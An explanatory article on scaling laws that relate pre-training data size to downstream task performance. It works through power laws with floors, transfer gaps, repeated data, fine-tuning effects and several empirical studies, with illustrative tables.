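# Scaling laws for pre-training data size and downstream transfer: when the power-law assumption fails

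## What does it mean to predict a downstream task from pre-training data size?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a machine-learning model's error to the amount of data and computation used to train it and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Developers fit one to small training runs and use it to plan large ones. The best-known laws describe error on the kind of data the model was trained on. But users usually want to know how well a model will do a particular task, such as translating a sentence or naming a bird, after it has learned from a much more general collection of text or images. Sometimes a simple formula based on the size of that collection predicts performance on the task well. In other cases, performance levels off, fluctuates or falls as the collection grows.

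### A model and its tests

In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 214 million pictures of living organisms, teaching it to match each picture with the organism's name and place in the tree of life. A first training stage like this, on a large general dataset, is called pre-training. They then tested the model on NABirds, a benchmark of bird photographs. It identified 74.9% of the photographs when given only the species names (a zero-shot test), 82.4% with one labelled photograph per species, and 92.4% with five. Tests with a handful of labelled examples are called few-shot tests; with language models, the examples usually go in the prompt.

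Someone with thousands of labelled bird photographs could train on them in two ways. A linear probe leaves the pre-trained model frozen and trains only a simple classifier on top of it. Fine-tuning continues training the model itself on the task data. Researchers call measurements on the pre-training data upstream and measurements on the later task downstream, so all the bird scores above are downstream.

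Such an experiment can vary three quantities: the pre-training data size, D_p (here 214 million images), the fine-tuning data size, D_f, and the model size, N, counted in parameters. In a few-shot test, D_f is the number of labelled examples. An earlier model in the same series, trained on about ten million images, reached 78.2% on the five-shot bird test, some fourteen points below the newer model. But Gu and colleagues also enlarged the model, and the new dataset covers far more species, so the difference does not isolate the effect of D_p. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to hold N and D_f fixed, vary D_p, and plot downstream error against D_p.

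### Power laws and floors

The usual starting point for such a plot is a power law, a relation in which error falls by a constant factor each time the data grows by a constant factor:

error = B / D^β

Here D is the amount of data, and B and β are positive constants that come from the fit. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(error) = log B − β · log D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −β. That is why power laws look straight on a graph with two logarithmic axes. With β = 0.3, ten times the data leaves 10^−0.3, or about half, of the error, and the next tenfold increase halves it again.

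Real errors rarely approach zero, because the next word of a text is partly unpredictable and test sets contain wrong labels. Adding a constant E to the power law accounts for this. The error approaches E as the data grows but never falls below it. On logarithmic axes, the constant also bends the power law's straight line into a curve. The slope at any point is −β multiplied by the fraction of the error that lies above E, so the curve starts out steep and ends up nearly flat. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trace the use of this form for neural networks to work by Cortes and colleagues in 1994.

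### How the laws came about

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of their datasets. When they enlarged the model along with the data, error followed a power law in all four domains. The exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that most theory had predicted. When they kept the model size fixed, a power law plus a constant fitted better. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. They also sketched a general learning curve, in which error stays close to that of guessing while data is scarce, then falls as a power law, then flattens once only irreducible error remains. They had seen this final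 stage only in toy problems, so for real applications it was a prediction.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended the work to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They measured cross-entropy loss, an average penalty that is larger when the model gives the correct next token (a word or a piece of one) a lower probability. Across datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.095, so ten times the data cut it by roughly a fifth. Their formula has no minimum above zero, though they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They also found diminishing returns when only the model or only the dataset grew.

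Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and wrote the loss as a sum:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have because the text itself is unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, disputed the published confidence intervals, so these constants are less certain than their two decimal places suggest.

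In an invented example of the additive law, model size is fixed, E is 1.7, the model-size term is 0.30, and the data term starts at 0.40 and shrinks with exponent 0.3 as the data grows.

| Pre-training data | E | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 10 times | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 100 times | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
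| 1,000 times | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Limit | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The law holds exactly, with the same exponent throughout, but the first tenfold increase in pre-training data lowers the loss by 0.20 and the third by only 0.05. On logarithmic axes the slope shrinks from about 0.05 to about 0.007, so the last few points would look like a plateau.

A larger model could bring the loss below 2.00, because 0.30 of that figure comes from the model's limited size. Suppose the model also grows tenfold, and its term shrinks with exponent 0.3 as well. Ten times the data then brings the loss to 1.70 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 2.05, which the original model needed a thousand times the data to reach. The 0.30 is invented but plausible, since the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give a model of one billion parameters a model-size term of about 0.35. A plateau in loss as data grows is therefore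 weak evidence about the limits of the data until somebody has tried a larger model.

### Why a downstream task is a different object

All three studies mainly measured error on data like the training data. A downstream task can have a different distribution (the mix of material the test examples come from) and a different metric, and there is often another stage of training between pre-training and the test.

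Scaling trends can hold when the test distribution changes. Kaplan and colleagues took models trained on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia, and found that the loss there stayed a roughly constant distance from the original loss. That test still measured next-token loss on ordinary prose, without fine-tuning. In a study of images, *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained models to match pictures with captions from a public collection, and compared them with OpenAI models of the same architecture trained on a private one. As computation grew, the public-data models' error fell more slowly on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark (exponent 0.11 against 0.16), but faster in finding the right image for a caption on the MS-COCO benchmark (0.08 against 0.05). The exact exponents are uncertain because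 the OpenAI side of the comparison rests on three models, but the reversal suggests that an exponent depends on the combination of training data and task.

The choice of metric matters even when nothing else changes. In the ImageNet experiments of Hestness and colleagues, error fell with exponent 0.31 when only the model's first guess counted, and 0.49 when any of its first five guesses could be correct. Accuracy also ranges only from chance level to 100%, and with fewer than about 25 training images per class, the models in those experiments did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2024) found that translation scores can even get worse as the loss improves.

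If the model is fine-tuned, the formula also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, D_f. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) fits a law with a transfer gap, a term that remains even with unlimited pre-training data.

### Checkpoints of one run

Training one model and saving copies of it, or checkpoints, along the way varies D_p with less compute than training a separate model for each dataset size. Isik and colleagues did this without repeating any examples, so each later checkpoint had seen a larger dataset. They then fine-tuned some of the checkpoints on translation. Barnett fine-tuned fifteen checkpoints of one 2.8-billion-parameter model, each on varying amounts of text.

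In many language-model runs, a checkpoint from the middle of training has a higher loss than a model whose schedule finished at that point. This is because these runs lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the planned end, and lowering it reduces the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this difference had misled Kaplan and colleagues by making short training look worse than it is, and that it contributed to their advice to spend extra computation mainly on larger models.

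Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured the difference. They took checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion, and compared them with complete runs of 20 and 40 billion. On general benchmarks, before any fine-tuning, the checkpoints were only about a third of a percentage point behind. The team then fine-tuned all four models on 100,000 examples and gave them sixteen attempts at each of the easiest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The share of problems solved at least once was:

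| | 20 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete run | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| Checkpoint | 11.4% | 9.4% |

In the checkpoints, doubling the pre-training data seemed to make the fine-tuned model worse, but in the complete runs it made no difference. Scores this low are noisy, and one of the four maths measures did rise between the two checkpoints. Still, a schedule that suits neither data size can make more data look harmful, and this is hard to predict from small gaps before fine-tuning.

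*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) offers a partial remedy: a constant learning rate followed by a short cooldown. One long run can then cover several data sizes, with a separate cooldown branching off at each. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.2 across benchmarks with this schedule and 46.3 with a cosine schedule. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the best peak learning rate may depend on the planned training length, in which case the branches are not quite equivalent to separate runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, tried simply pooling mid-run checkpoints into a fit, which made fits steadier in some cases but gave no reliable benefit.

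Even with a well-chosen schedule, a single pass through the data confounds data size with the number of parameter updates. A checkpoint that has seen more examples has also had more updates, so the curve shows only their combined effect.

### Separate runs on subsets

The alternative is to cut the dataset into portions and train a new model on each. Hestness and colleagues shuffled their data first, so that small portions would resemble the whole, and roughly doubled the portion size at each step. Each run can have its own schedule, but the experimenter has to decide how long to train on a small portion, because a single pass gives the model few updates and more passes repeat examples.

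Kaplan and colleagues trained on each subset until the test loss stopped falling, so the number of updates and the number of passes over the data could both differ between subsets. Their smallest subset held about 20 million tokens, enough for only 40 updates per pass, and their joint formula for model and data size did not fit the results from that subset.

Once examples repeat, "data size" can mean either the number of unique tokens, U, or the total number of tokens seen, D = U × R, where R is the number of passes (epochs). Cherti and colleagues varied the two separately, using 80 million, 400 million or about 2 billion unique image-caption pairs and 3, 13 or 34 billion pairs seen, with a schedule fitted to each length. For their smaller models, going from 400 million to 2 billion unique pairs brought no gain, or even a loss, at 3 or 13 billion pairs seen, but a clear gain at 34 billion.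 For a larger model, going from 13 to 34 billion pairs seen brought almost no gain with 400 million unique pairs, but a clear gain with 2 billion. Someone who had varied only one of the two quantities could have reported a plateau in either case.

The additive law does not cover repeated data because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, it assumes that the model sees every token once. This gap matters more now because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of public text. *Universal scaling law* (2026) analyses runs of up to 50 trillion tokens, about two thousand times the largest dataset of Kaplan and colleagues. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that, among models trained on the same total number of tokens, those with less unique data had consistently higher loss.

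*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures the value of repeated tokens by the amount of fresh text that would have lowered the loss equally. In models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when the training budget was at most 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it was 300. Repetition was harmful where unique data per parameter was scarcest. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a one-epoch run for comparison ended with a higher loss than that run. In a separate set of runs on a fixed body of text, the loss reached its minimum after about 15 epochs for a model of 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one of 2 billion. Plotted against total tokens, the loss in such runs turns upward even when the task, metric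 and fine-tuning stay the same.

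## When does transfer follow a power law with a floor?

A rendering program can automatically label the objects it draws, so it can produce almost any number of labelled pictures. These are attractive for pre-training when labelled photographs are scarce, but they may differ so much from photographs that making more no longer helps. *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer* (Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2021) proposed using a power law with a floor to tell when this happens. The height of the floor depends on the amount of fine-tuning data.

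### From three requirements to a formula

Let L(n, s) be the test error on a task after pre-training on n examples and fine-tuning on s. These are the D_p and D_f of the previous section. In a preliminary experiment, Mikami and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on rendered pictures and fine-tuned it on varying amounts of ImageNet. With s held fixed, the error flattened as n grew. With n held fixed, it kept falling along a straight line on logarithmic axes as s grew. From these patterns they drew up three requirements:

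1. With unlimited fine-tuning data, L(n, s) goes to zero, whatever n is.
2. With unlimited pre-training data and a fixed s, L(n, s) approaches a constant.
3. Without pre-training, L(0, s) = B · s^−β, an ordinary power law.

The first leaves out irreducible error, which an added constant can put back.

Requirements 1 and 3 suggest that pre-training acts only on the coefficient in front of s^−β, so that L(n, s) = g(n) · s^−β. By requirement 2, g(n) has to level off as n grows. A power law plus a constant does this, which gives the full law:

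L(n, s) = δ(γ + n^−α) · s^−β

Here α and β set how fast the error falls with each kind of data, γ sets where the benefit of pre-training runs out, and δ sets the overall scale. If s stays fixed, δ · s^−β is just a number, and the law simplifies to

error = D · n^−α + C, with D = δ · s^−β and C = δγ · s^−β

D is now a coefficient rather than an amount of data. C is the transfer gap, the error that would remain after unlimited pre-training with a given amount of fine-tuning data.

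A law in which pre-training changed the exponent β could also satisfy all three requirements, so this formula is not the only option. Strictly, it breaks requirement 3, because n^−α is infinite at n = 0. Barnett points out that replacing n with n + 1 fixes this.

In an invented example, D = 10, α = 0.5 and C = 0.2. The error is 0.52 with 1,000 pre-training images, 0.36 with 4,000, 0.28 with 16,000 and 0.24 with 64,000. A developer needs 40,000 images to reach an error of 0.25 and a million to reach 0.21. No number of images will bring the error down to 0.15, although the first three measurements look like steady progress towards it. To reach 0.15, the developer has to lower C, for instance by using different pre-training images or collecting more task data.

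### Why the two kinds of data multiply

Mikami and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error with the same form as their full law. The proof covers a two-layer network trained on noiseless data to predict a number, with squared error as the loss. The network learns one function in pre-training, then the sum of that function and a second one in fine-tuning. The inputs come from the same distribution in both stages, and fine-tuning includes a penalty for moving the weights away from their pre-trained values.

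The product in the law comes from choosing the strength of this penalty, λ. A strong penalty makes the new function harder to learn, which adds an error proportional to λ^(2r), where r is between 0.5 and 1 and is larger for smoother functions. A weak penalty makes the error left over from pre-training, R, take longer to wear off, which adds a term proportional to R/(λs), where s is the amount of fine-tuning data. In the simplest case of the proof, the λ that balances these two terms gives a total error proportional to (R/s)^(2r/(2r+1)). Because R is divided by s, more fine-tuning data reduces the effect of the error left over from pre-training.

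Older theories often assume that the pre-trained part of the network, the backbone, stays frozen while a new output layer learns the task. Later training then cannot correct the backbone's error, which adds to the output layer's error. A bound by Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, which Mikami and colleagues contrast with their own, has the form A · n^−1/2 + B · s^−1/2. This form conflicts with requirement 1 because the first term does not shrink as s grows.

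Suppose the developer in the invented example collects four times as much fine-tuning data and β is 0.5. Under the multiplicative law, every error halves. Under the additive law, if the floor of 0.20 is the fine-tuning term, that term halves and every error drops by 0.10.

| Pre-training images | Original error | Multiplicative law, 4 times the task data | Additive law, 4 times the task data |
|---|---|---|---|
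| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 4,000 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 16,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 64,000 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both laws produce the same original curve when the amount of fine-tuning data is fixed, so distinguishing them requires an experiment that varies both n and s.

The theorem has the same form as the fitted law but gives it only limited support. It is an upper bound, so real errors may fall faster. Its version of γ also shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, which means the theorem's floor comes from limited network width. Developers are more concerned with the floor caused by the difference between rendered pictures and photographs, which the theorem cannot describe because it assumes one distribution of inputs throughout.

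In other theoretical work, pre-training can improve the exponent as well as lower the coefficient. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) derives a bound in which the exponent on the fine-tuning data improves as pre-training data grows. For ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) identifies regimes where combining the two datasets gives a better exponent than using either alone.

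### Rendered pictures and real photographs

For their main experiments, Mikami and colleagues rendered rooms containing about ten objects each, with random textures, lights and camera positions. They pre-trained networks on four tasks: naming the objects, locating them, labelling every pixel, and estimating which way each surface faces. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1% of each of three photo datasets: about 12,000 images from ImageNet for classification, 1,000 from MS-COCO for locating objects, and 200 from ADE20K for labelling pixels.

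The pre-training sets ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 images, each twice the size of the one before. Because the program took ten pictures of each scene, the largest set held only about 6,400 different scenes. The number of training steps was the same for every set, so in the object-location task, for example, the network went through the smallest set about 14,400 times and the largest 225 times. These curves therefore measure the effect of adding distinct images while the amount of training stays fixed.

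The simplified law fitted most of the twelve task pairs closely, but seven noisy points do not reliably determine three constants. Mikami and colleagues illustrate the problem with two curves that have the same floor of 0.5, one with D = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the other with D = 1 and α = 0.5. Both give an error of about 0.53 at 1,000 images, and they differ by only 0.002 at 64,000. To get stable results, the team fixed D at 0.48, the median across all settings, and fitted only α and C. They did this for convenience, as their own derivation implies that D should change with the task and the amount of fine-tuning data.

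The weakest fits involved the 200 ADE20K images. When the networks had pre-trained on surface directions, the estimate of α was so unstable that the team left it out. In that case, and when the networks had pre-trained on naming objects, some measured errors were below the fitted floor, C. These values of C therefore cannot be the lowest error that pre-training can achieve, and they reflect noise or a wrong curve.

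A separate experiment tested the full law by varying both kinds of data, with 2% to 64% of ImageNet for fine-tuning. The law fitted all the results well with a single set of constants (α = 0.544, β = 0.322, γ = 0.478 and δ = 41.8). These give a transfer gap of roughly 77% error when fine-tuning on 2% of ImageNet and about 25% when fine-tuning on 64%. If n counts images, as in the other fits, going from 1,000 to 64,000 rendered pictures lowers the predicted error by only about 4% in relative terms, whatever the value of s. The good fit is therefore mainly evidence about fine-tuning data, and weaker evidence of how the effect of pre-training data declines.

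Across five ResNet models, from 18 to 152 layers, the gap C fell roughly as a power law in model size for both task pairs that the team tried. This supports the previous section's caution that a plateau may come from the model. The law for pre-training data size also held for two target tasks when the team extended pre-training on object location to 1.28 million images.

Mikami and colleagues also found that showing several objects instead of one, randomising the lights and randomising the background all reduced the gap. These changes also made α smaller, so the error took more images to approach its new, lower floor. Adding texture to the objects made the gap larger. They suspect that texture let the networks identify objects by their surfaces, so the networks learned less about shape. That is plausible, but the objects changed too, since the untextured set contained only the 58 industrial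 parts from a collection of 173 objects. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of texture from the effect of the choice of objects.

### Transfer gaps in a language model

Barnett carried the law over to text. His fifteen checkpoints come from Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, and span 0.5 billion to 299 billion tokens of pre-training on the Pile, a large and mostly English text collection. He fine-tuned each checkpoint on five kinds of data until the loss stopped improving, and fitted

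loss = (A · n^−α + G) · s^−β + E

Here n is the number of pre-training steps, each of about 2.1 million tokens, and E is the loss that neither kind of data removes. Barnett calls G the transfer gap. The counterpart of C is G · s^−β, which is measured as loss above E. The last two columns of the table give its value for the smallest and largest fine-tuning sets, calculated from his fitted values.

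| Fine-tuning data | G (95% interval) | α | β | E | Gap at s = 10 | Gap at s = 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional biographies | 2.570 (2.34–3.05) | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 (0.95–1.98) | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Enron emails | 0.595 (0.44–0.86) | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Cat genome | 0.548 (0.52–0.60) | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
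| Mathematics papers | 0.166 (0.00–0.17) | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Barnett describes fifteen fine-tuning runs per checkpoint and dataset, which would make 1,125 runs across 15 checkpoints and 5 datasets. But he states a total of 750 and lists ten fine-tuning sizes. Ten is almost certainly right, since 15 × 10 × 5 = 750 and he also reports 150 results per dataset. He gives the sizes as 10 to 1,100 tokens, so even the largest set is only about two pages of text.

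The fitted gap G for the cat genome data is about a fifth of that for the fictional biographies, which are in ordinary English. This is surprising, because training mostly on English should help little with predicting DNA, which would suggest a large gap. Barnett's explanation is that the genome data has little structure to learn. A model predicting random digits would also have a tiny gap, because once it has learned that the digits are random, further knowledge cannot improve its predictions. The high value of E, 2.677, fits this explanation.

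But E is an extrapolation to unlimited fine-tuning data from sets of at most 1,100 tokens. If DNA has patterns that take far more data to learn, the fit would count the loss from missing them as part of E, which would make the estimated G small. The genome losses were also the most erratic of the five datasets. Barnett reports a comparison of formulas only for the fictional biographies, where a version without E predicted held-out results equally well. At least for that dataset, the measurements hardly determine how much of the loss belongs to E.

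Even if every fitted constant is exact, the gaps are hard to rank because β differs between datasets, so the order can change with the amount of fine-tuning data. G is the gap at s = 1, which is outside the measured range. On the fitted curves, the genome's gap is more than twice that of the mathematics papers at ten tokens of fine-tuning data, equal to it at 1,100 tokens, and smaller beyond that. A large gap also doesn't imply a high loss. At 1,100 tokens and with unlimited pre-training, the predicted loss is about 1.62 on the fictional biographies and 1.87 on the mathematics papers, because E is much lower for the biographies.

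Barnett interprets G as a measure of how close two distributions are. The Enron emails don't fit this interpretation well, because they were part of the pre-training data, yet their G is more than three times that of mathematics papers written after the data was collected. G probably also reflects how much there is to learn in a dataset and how much of it a few hundred tokens can convey.

### Later tests of the law

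Materials science has supplied the most tests, because simulations are plentiful and laboratory measurements are few. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, pre-trained small networks on up to about 70,000 simulated polymers and fine-tuned them on measured properties. For the refractive index, the fitted gap was practically zero, so in principle the error could keep falling as simulations were added. But the exponent was 0.0145, so ten times the simulations would cut the error by only about 3%, and halving it would take some 10^20 times as many.

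Their results for density show how much a fitted floor can depend on the way it is fitted. When they varied only the simulations, the error appeared to be heading for zero. When they varied both kinds of data and fitted the full law with an added constant, they obtained

error = (0.0192 + 0.338 · n^−0.265) · s^−0.239 + 0.0535

With about 600 measured polymers, this equation has a floor of 0.058. It gives an error of 0.061 for the full set of simulations, so adding more could reduce the error by at most 0.003. The two fits describe largely the same experiment but lead to opposite advice about running more simulations.

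Minami and colleagues also found a case where the full law failed. To predict how well polymers mix with solvents, they trained a network on simulated and measured data together, with no separate fine-tuning stage. Adding measurements made the simulations more useful and the curve steeper, which contradicts the multiplicative law. This failure is consistent with the theory, which depends on starting from pre-trained weights.

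In *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications*, Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) applied the simplified law far more widely. They pre-trained on each of 43 simulated properties and fine-tuned on each of 61 measured ones, 2,623 pairs in all. They found significant scaling in 635 pairs, about a quarter, and clear harm from pre-training in less than 7%. They counted scaling as significant when the fitted curve lay far enough below the error of a network without pre-training. Meeting that criterion shows that pre-training helped, but not whether a power law with a floor describes the improvement better than another curve would.

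Two of Yoshida and colleagues' plateaus also have an explanation outside the pre-training data. The curves for thermal conductivity and thermal expansion levelled off at around 10,000 simulated polymers. Only 39 measured values of thermal conductivity were available, and the measurements of thermal expansion varied widely. They note that more simulations cannot overcome the limits of the experimental data. A developer who saw only the plateau might pay for a better simulator when the problem was the laboratory measurements.

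For images, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses an additive law, with separate power-law terms for pre-training data, model size and fine-tuning data, although its models were fine-tuned. For error rate, the exponent for pre-training data was between 0.41 and 0.62 on three of the four target datasets, but it was 10.129 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. At that exponent, each doubling of the pre-training data would divide the pre-training term by more than 1,100. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of CIFAR-10, but the exponent for cross-entropy loss on the same dataset was an ordinary 0.667. The fit probably failed to separate the pre-training term from the others, so it is poor evidence for an additive law.

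Language-model researchers have mostly preferred a product of power laws. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) lists the law of Mikami and colleagues alongside a formula by Zhang and colleagues, which multiplies a power of the fine-tuning data by a power of either the model size or the pre-training data, then adds a constant. This formula has no separate transfer gap, so its entire floor is loss that more fine-tuning data could not remove either. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits the same kind of product to the fine-tuning loss on different parts of the Pile, using model size instead of pre-training data.

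Few of these studies used the law to predict results at larger data sizes and then checked the prediction. Petrosyan, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cheap Synthetic Pretraining Improves Indoor Radio-Map Prediction*, did so for models that predict how radio signals weaken inside a building. They pre-trained on the output of a fast, crude simulator and fine-tuned on five benchmark tasks. Each pre-training size had its own learning-rate cooldown, which avoids the problem of unfinished schedules. They averaged the errors over the five tasks, relative to the error at 2 million samples, and fitted the law to the results at 2, 4, 8 and 16 million. For a ResNet-101 network the fit was

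relative error = 0.755 + 0.250 · (n / 2 million)^−0.409

At 32, 64 and 128 million samples, this curve missed the measured averages by 3.3% on average. A separate fit for a second architecture, Swin-T, missed by 7.1%. This is better evidence than a close fit to the points used to fit the curve, but it is still modest. The team fitted three constants to only four points, and the ResNet-101 curve falls only from 0.86 at 16 million samples to 0.80 at 128 million, so a 3% miss is large compared with the change it predicts.

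The measured errors did not fall at every step either. The average error was lowest at 64 million samples for ResNet-101 and at 32 million for Swin-T, where it was 6.55 decibels before rising to 6.95 by 128 million. With one pre-training run per architecture, these reversals could be due to chance. The power law failed more clearly when the team froze the network and withheld both the wall materials and the few measured signal values it normally receives as input. The error then grew as pre-training increased to 32 million samples, whereas a power law with a floor cannot rise as long as D and α are positive.

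## How does the amount of fine-tuning data change the value of pre-training?

In the multiplicative law, fine-tuning data enters only through the factor s^−β, which multiplies everything else. If a longer pre-training run cuts the error by 40% with a hundred fine-tuning examples, it also does so with a million. But the absolute reduction is smaller with a million examples because the error is already lower.

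The table compares the values of Barnett's law after 1,000 steps of pre-training (about 2 billion tokens) and after 143,000 steps (about 300 billion), using the constants he fitted for the fictional biographies.

| Fine-tuning tokens | Loss after 2 billion | Loss after 300 billion | Absolute gain | Cut in the loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.35 | 41% |
| 1,100 | 2.40 | 1.64 | 0.76 | 41% |

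The percentage gain is constant only for the part of the loss above the irreducible loss, E. As a share of the total loss, the gain falls from about 35% to 31%.

Mikami and colleagues concluded that pre-training contributes relatively little when task data is plentiful, but is indispensable for tasks such as depth estimation, where someone has to label every pixel. An additive law leads to a different conclusion, because it implies that the absolute gain from pre-training is the same at every fine-tuning size.

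### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez et al. (2021) expressed the value of pre-training as an amount of task data. They trained some transformers on Python code from scratch and pre-trained others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size would need to reach the same loss. The effective data transferred, D_T, is that amount minus the Python used for fine-tuning. For example, if a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters matches a from-scratch model trained on 51 million, D_T is 50 million characters.

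Their fitted formula is

D_T = k · (D_F)^a · N^b

where D_F is the fine-tuning data in characters (the D_f of earlier sections) and N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings that represent tokens and their positions.

| Pre-training data | k | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The formula applies when task data is scarce, which the team defined as at most a tenth of the amount needed to bring a model within about 1% of its best possible loss.

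For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, (D_F)^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774. Multiplying these by k gives a D_T of about 1.4 × 10^8 characters, about 470 times the fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues use the same case as an illustration and read a factor of about 1,000 off the loss curves. The fit covers several orders of magnitude in both model size and data, so it can be off by a factor of two at a single point.

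With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only by a factor of 1.5, so its ratio to the fine-tuning set falls from about 470 to about 72. At 300,000 characters, pre-training on the text-and-code mixture gives a higher ratio, about 1,800. The mixture's advantage over plain text also shrinks as the amount of Python grows, because the mixture has a smaller exponent a.

Hernandez and colleagues held pre-training data size fixed, so it does not appear in the formula. Their results measure the value of a given pre-training run compared with none, but do not directly show whether more pre-training text would have helped.

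They do bear on the multiplicative law, though. Suppose that pre-training lowers the coefficient of the error from B to B′ and leaves the exponent β alone. A from-scratch model with s₂ examples then matches a fine-tuned model with s examples when

B · s₂^−β = B′ · s^−β, so s₂ = s · (B/B′)^(1/β)

Pre-training would then multiply the effective amount of task data by the same factor at every fine-tuning size. Barnett attempted this comparison, but an algebra error gives a factor below one, which would mean that pre-training always makes task data less useful. The corrected factor is above one and constant, whereas the factor Hernandez and colleagues measured falls steeply as fine-tuning data increases.

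The most likely reason is that pre-training also lowers the exponent, so a pre-trained model gains less from each tenfold increase in task data. If the from-scratch loss follows a power law, then with D_T proportional to (D_F)^0.18, the fine-tuned model's exponent is only about 0.18 times the from-scratch exponent. This estimate is rough because the researchers could not find a formula that fitted their from-scratch runs well.

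### Ossification

With more than 100 million characters of Python, pre-training on text hurt models with one million parameters, which reached a lower loss when trained from scratch. Small fine-tuned models did worse than those trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and suggested that pre-training set the weights in a way that later training could not undo. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a different effect, catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pre-training lowers performance.

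Poor tuning could also explain the result. The team used training settings chosen for learning natural language from scratch. They tried a few other learning rates, but only for larger models with little fine-tuning data, the opposite of the conditions in which ossification appeared. They acknowledge that better tuning might remove the effect and that large models might behave differently. A separate problem is that training on small datasets ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise.

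Estimates of D_T are also least reliable when task data is plentiful. The loss curves for different amounts of data then lie almost on top of each other, so a tiny change in loss corresponds to a large change in estimated data.

### Object detection with and without pre-training

Computer-vision researchers had already found that plentiful task data could make pre-training unnecessary. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained detectors on portions of MS-COCO, starting either from random weights or from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. They scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects and draws more accurate boxes around them.

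| COCO images | AP with pre-training | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |

The from-scratch detectors needed more training steps. On the full dataset, a short schedule gave scores of 40.3 with pre-training and 36.8 without, and the gap closed only when both detectors trained about three times as long. An experimenter who stopped early would have mistaken faster learning for a better final result. On the subsets, He and colleagues chose the settings to suit the pre-trained detectors. At 1,000 images they also tuned the from-scratch detector separately, which raised its score to 5.4, still far below the pre-trained detector's score.

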